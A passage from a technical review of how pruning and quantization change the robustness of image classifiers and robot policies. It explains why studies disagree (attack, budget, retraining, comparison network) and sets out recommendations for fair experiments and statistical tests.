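The losses grew as the tasks got harder. On the mildest alterations, every method kept π0.5 and GR00T within about two percentage points of their original success rates. On the hardest, QuantVLA lowered GR00T's success rate from 56.2% to 43.8%. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a rounding error is harmless when the policy is confident but can change a decision that is already uncertain. A rounding error can likewise change an image classifier's prediction when its margin is small.

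Errors in the policy's output on recorded images did not predict these losses. On π0.5, the average error varied about twentyfold among simple rounding, AWQ and GPTQ, yet their success rates were nearly the same. The software made more difference than the choice among these methods. The same 16-bit π0.5 file scored 3.7 points lower on altered tasks when it ran on ActQuant's software than on the researchers' own, so the researchers compared every quantized policy with an original running on the same software.

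The comparison on altered tasks could reliably detect only differences of about 2 to 2.5 points, so simple rounding may still cause smaller losses. The alterations resemble common corruptions and natural shifts more than attacks, because they were not chosen to defeat a particular policy. The results therefore don't show how well a 4-bit policy would perform if an adversary altered the camera image.

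## Why studies of compression and robustness disagree

Two studies can compress similar networks and reach opposite conclusions without either making an error. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that results on pruning depend on what researchers remove, when, by what criterion and under which kind of training. Pavlitska and colleagues add retraining and the size of the comparison network. Each row of the table shows how one such choice can reverse a result:

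| What differs | Networks | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2-bit ResNet-18 with tanh, compared with full precision | White-box PGD: 20.5 points better | Examples from another network: 4.0 points worse |
| Perturbation size | HARP and HYDRA on CIFAR-10 | Small budgets: HARP better | Large budgets: HYDRA better |
| Norm | LeNet-300-100 at 98% sparsity, compared with dense | ℓ∞ (FGSM): 11.6 points better | ℓ2 (DeepFool): changes 20% smaller suffice |
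| Kind of training | Heavily pruned wide ResNet, compared with dense | Ordinary: less robust | Adversarial: more robust |
| Sparsity | ResNet-18 on Imagenette, compared with dense | 50%: 1.7 points better | 93.75%: 12.4 points worse |
| Retraining | Adversarially trained ResNet-20, rounded to 4 bits | None (PTQ): 1.4 points better | QAT on clean images: 46.3 points worse |
| Starting width | Robust lottery tickets on MNIST | Small network: search fails | VGG-16: search succeeds |
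| Comparison network | VGG-16 pruned to 99% by HYDRA | Dense original: 10.2 points worse | Same sparsity, trained from scratch: 17.1 points better |

The evidence is strongest for attack, perturbation size, sparsity, retraining and the comparison network, because little else varies within each of those rows. It is weaker for the other three rows because the attack also varies in the norm row, the architecture also varies in the width row, and studies of ordinary and adversarial training seldom use the same perturbation budget.

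### Attack, budget and norm

A robustness comparison between two networks can depend on which one was used to craft the adversarial examples. Jordao and Pedrini crafted FGSM examples on a dense ResNet-56 and on its pruned version, then tested both networks on each set. The dense network had 21.6% accuracy on its own examples and the pruned one had 25.3% on its own, but each had 33% to 34% on the other's. The pruned network would therefore look more than 11 points better if both were tested only on the dense network's examples, and more than 7 points worse if both were tested only on the pruned network's.

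Comparing networks at a single perturbation budget can be misleading, even if the attack is strong. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked published CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. At a budget of 1/255, an adversarially trained network had 62% accuracy and one trained with a different robust loss had 57%. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had 32% and the other had 43%, and at 8/255 they had 8% and 27%. Of the 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness that they checked, 12 gave results for only one budget.

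Changing the norm similarly reversed which of two networks was more robust. One was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and the other at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. These networks were not compressed, but nothing about compression would prevent such a reversal.

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that quantization could improve or reduce robustness to simple gradient attacks, depending on the attack's strength. Pavlitska and colleagues report that quantization had no effect beyond a critical strength, as one would expect once an attack fools both the quantized and original networks on nearly every image. For example, Barsbey and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained vision transformer whose accuracy was 11.1% at an attack strength of 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

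### Training before and after compression

Adversarial training can change how pruning affects a network's robustness. Wang, Ding and colleagues found that after ordinary training, a heavily pruned wide ResNet was less robust than the dense one. Pavlitska and colleagues report that with PGD adversarial training, removing 80% to 94% of the weights made the network more robust than the original but reduced its clean accuracy.

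The perturbation budget used in adversarial training can affect robustness far more than rounding does. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested wide ResNets on transferred PGD examples. At a test budget of 6/255, accuracy was 39.5% for a network trained at 2/255 and 63.3% for one trained at 10/255. Rounding the output of one layer changed these scores by about half a percentage point at most. The best training budget also depended on the test budget, rising from 4/255 for a test at 2/255 to 10/255 for a test at 6/255. If a compressed network and its original were trained at different budgets, the difference could easily hide any effect of compression.

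Training after compression can matter just as much. Jordao and Pedrini trained one pruned ResNet-56 shape in four ways and compared each result with the dense network:

| Training of the pruned network | Change under FGSM | Change with a black square over the image centre |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the dense network's weights | +3.68 | +2.76 |
| From new random weights, as long as the dense network | +3.64 | −0.71 |
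| From new random weights, twice as long | +1.64 | −0.60 |
| From the dense network's weights at epoch 50 | +1.40 | −5.41 |

The architecture is the same in every row, so the change in training alone shifted the FGSM result by more than two points and reversed the result for covered images. Longer training might have changed the dense network's score too, so a fair test should train that network for longer. On corrupted images, Diffenderfer and colleagues also found that whether pruning helped or hurt depended on what the remaining weights learned afterward.

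### What is removed, and from how large a network

Studies that prune networks to the same sparsity can still disagree about robustness, because a network that started smaller has fewer weights left and because the pattern of zeros affects how much the remaining weights can amplify a perturbation.

In quantization, where the rounding happens can change the result. Lin and colleagues note that reducing the colour depth of input images had worked as a defence in earlier research, but rounding the hidden layers in the same way made their networks less robust.

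A wide starting network might help for reasons unrelated to pruning. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) widened image classifiers and used a fixed random mask to keep the number of weights constant. Accuracy improved, and width accounted for most of the gain until the networks became so sparse that they no longer fitted the training data well. Width could also explain why pruning large networks often preserves more robustness, but this is only a plausible guess because the tests measured only clean accuracy.

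### The comparison network

A developer deciding whether to compress a network needs to compare the compressed version with the dense original. If the original does not fit on the device, the useful comparison is with a small network of the same size as the compressed one. The HYDRA results in the first table show that a pruned network can be less robust than the dense original but much more robust than a small network of its own size.

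Comparing a small sparse network with a large dense one can mistake an effect of size for an effect of sparsity. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added noise to the screens that game-playing networks take as input, and compared dense and sparse networks with 10%, 50% and 100% of the standard number of weights. Smaller networks generally tolerated strong noise better than larger ones. At equal size, sparse networks still did better on average under strong noise, but the dense one was the most robust in the game Qbert. Under weak noise there was usually little difference.

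A fair comparison between a sparse and a dense network must match their initialization as well as their size. *Keep the Gradients Flowing* (2021) compares sparse and dense networks that have the same number of active weights, with initial values drawn from the same distribution in each layer. It measures test accuracy, but the same matching would also suit a robustness test.

### Relative and absolute scores

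Two studies with identical measurements can still disagree because they score them differently. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Score | Dense | Pruned | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 90% | Dense |
| Corrupted accuracy | 55% | 54% | Dense |
| Points lost to corruption | 40 | 36 | Pruned |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 58% | 60% | Pruned |

Suppose a dense network classifies 95% of clean images and 55% of corrupted images correctly, while a pruned network classifies 90% and 54% correctly. The pruned network keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under corruption, 60% (54/90) compared with 58% (55/95). But the dense network is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, so it is the better one to use if size doesn't matter. A network that gives the same answer for every image keeps 100% of its clean accuracy, because corruption never changes its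 answer, but that accuracy is only 10% on ten equally common classes.

The same reversal occurs in the PTQ results of Guesmi and colleagues. Under attack, the rounded network was 11.7 points less accurate than the original but kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy.

The ratio helps answer the narrower question of whether compression harms robustness more than it harms accuracy in general. Barsbey and colleagues therefore reported it alongside robust accuracy.

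### The steps of quantization

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, by Li and colleagues, attributes the conflicting findings on quantization to differences in procedure. Using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they varied the starting weights, the training during quantization and the number of bits. Quantization-aware training ran for 60 epochs from trained weights or 200 from random ones.

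The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for every procedure that kept substantial robustness. Imitation means training the quantized network to match a robust full-precision teacher. The last column is Li and colleagues' summary of what happens as the number of bits falls.

| Training during quantization | Starting weights | 32-bit | 4-bit | Change | Their summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PTQ) | Adversarially trained | 46.43% | 47.84% | +1.41 | Falls |
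| Adversarial QAT | Adversarially trained | 46.34% | 48.48% | +2.14 | Best at moderate precision |
| Adversarial QAT | Random | 46.83% | 45.83% | −1.00 | Falls |
| Adversarial QAT | Ordinarily trained | 41.25% | 50.29% | +9.04 | Rises |
| Imitation | Adversarially trained | 47.87% | 45.10% | −2.77 | Falls |
| Imitation | Random | 40.66% | 34.58% | −6.08 | Falls |
| Imitation | Ordinarily trained | 31.64% | 19.40% | −12.24 | Best at moderate precision |

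The numbers support the general claim that procedure matters, but they support the individual trends less strongly. The PTQ scores contradict the summary. With adversarial QAT from adversarially trained weights, robustness rose with each reduction in precision down to 4 bits, so moderate precision was not the best. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so changes of one or two points could be chance.

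Their comparison also changes the perturbation budget along with the training. They found that lower precision helped networks without adversarial training at budgets of up to 2/255, but they tested the adversarially trained networks at 8/255. The ordinary networks had to be tested at smaller budgets because they had no accuracy left at 8/255. Testing the adversarially trained networks at 1/255 as well would have shown whether the training or the budget accounts for the different trends.

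Some of the conflict may also come from how Li and colleagues classified earlier papers. They list Lin and colleagues among those who found that lower precision increases robustness, but Lin and colleagues found this only with their penalty on stretching, and conventional rounding reduced robustness. Li and colleagues list Xiao and colleagues among those who found the opposite, although Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 became more accurate under PGD as precision fell.

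### Does structured pruning help or harm?

Jordao and Pedrini concluded that removing filters makes networks more robust, while Barsbey and colleagues concluded that structured compressibility makes them less robust. Jordao and Pedrini used a weak attack, FGSM, which may have exaggerated the size of the gain. The choice of FGSM does not by itself explain the opposite conclusions, because Barsbey and colleagues also ran it and still found harm.

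More importantly, Jordao and Pedrini removed about 10% of the filters from an ordinary ResNet-56, whereas Barsbey and colleagues mostly left all the filters in place and used a training penalty to concentrate the weight in a few of them.

Suppose a layer has four filters with absolute row sums of 10, 9, 8 and 1. Its ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest of these, 10. Deleting the weakest filter leaves the norm at 10, and it can't increase the next layer's row sums, because that layer receives fewer inputs. A penalty that concentrates the same total weight in fewer filters might produce row sums of 22, 4, 1 and 1, which raises the norm to 22 without deleting any filters. The theory therefore predicts harm from concentrating the weight, but not from deleting a few weak filters, unless later training makes the remaining ones more unequal.

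The two sets of results also overlap. Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-18 and wide ResNet became slightly more robust under a weak penalty, then less robust as the penalty grew. Their VGG-16 showed no early gain. Jordao and Pedrini also found that robustness rose in ResNet-56 and MobileNetV2 but fell in VGG-16.

| Difference | Jordao and Pedrini | Barsbey and colleagues | Does it explain the conflict? |
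|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the network | About 10% of filters removed | Weight concentrated in a few filters | Probably the main cause; a stronger penalty turned a small gain into a loss |
| Attack | FGSM | Mainly AutoPGD | Not by itself; FGSM also showed harm |
| ℓ∞ budget, ordinary training | 8/255 | 2/255 | Plausible but untested |
| Training after pruning | 200 epochs | Usually no pruning | It affects the size of the gain |
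| Architecture | Loss in VGG-16 | No early gain in VGG-16 | Plausible; other settings also differed |

When Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it on clean images, robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images can destroy robustness by itself, but the same pattern appeared with adversarial fine-tuning. Heavy filter pruning can therefore reduce robustness even without a penalty during the original training.

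The two conclusions are compatible if each is limited to what the experiments tested. Several attacks provide good evidence that strong concentration of the weight harms robustness. Removing a few filters from a residual network may help slightly, but the evidence for this is a gain under one weak attack. Someone could test the explanation by measuring how unequal the filters in Jordao and Pedrini's networks are, then attacking those networks with AutoPGD at 2/255.

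### A fair comparison

A fair experiment needs at least four kinds of network:

1. The dense original.
2. The same original with as much further training as the compressed network receives.
3. The compressed network.
4. A small dense network with the same number of weights, trained for just as long in total.

All the networks should be trained on the same images and, if the training is adversarial, with the same attack and budget. Comparing the third network with the second isolates the effect of compression, and comparing it with the fourth shows whether starting with a large network was worthwhile. For quantization, the fourth network should instead take up the same memory as the third. With four sparsities and five random seeds, the experiment needs 50 networks. This is feasible on CIFAR-10, where Diffenderfer and colleagues made 750 pruned networks.

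Studies need several seeds because chance can change which method ranks higher. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits in eight combinations of model and test. In five of them, drawing a different calibration sample from the same text reversed the ranking. Pruning studies should also vary the initial weights and the order of the training images.

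Every network should be tested on adversarial examples made against it and on examples transferred from the others. AutoAttack, with rescaled scores and the straight-through estimator for quantized networks, is a reasonable minimum, but stronger tests exist. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that search for the smallest successful change to an input. Their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks in the ℓ2 norm and on up to 10 of 13 in ℓ∞.

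Such attacks also give a network's accuracy at every budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed reporting this curve instead of a single score. Scionis and colleagues found that changing AutoAttack's ℓ2 budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking. They propose a single score based on the gap between a network's curve and the best accuracy any tested network achieves at each budget. Because that score depends on which other networks are tested and can hide a point where two curves cross that matters to a developer, studies should report the curves alongside it.

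Finally, studies should test the networks on the same items, as Bukhari and colleagues did with robot policies, and compare the results item by item. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this for compressed language models with a version of McNemar's test. The test ignores items that both models get right or both get wrong, and checks whether one model gets more of the remaining items right than chance would explain.

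In a hypothetical test of 1,000 attacked images, only the dense network is right on 60, only the pruned network is right on 40, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. If the networks were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the dense one would occur about 3% of the time, so the two-point gap in accuracy is probably real. If both networks have about 50% accuracy and the analysis wrongly treats their scores as independent, the calculated probability is about 19%, and the gap looks like noise.

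Failing to find a difference does not prove that two networks are equally robust. For that, Singh recommends choosing a margin m in advance and estimating the number of items needed:

n ≈ 6.18 · d / m²

Here d is the share of items on which exactly one network is right. A sample of the size given by the formula has an 80% chance of confirming that the networks differ by less than m if they are truly equal, with a 5% risk of a false confirmation. If d is 10%, a margin of one point requires about 6,200 images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has enough. With the 256 images that Merkle and colleagues used in each run, the smallest possible margin would be about five points.
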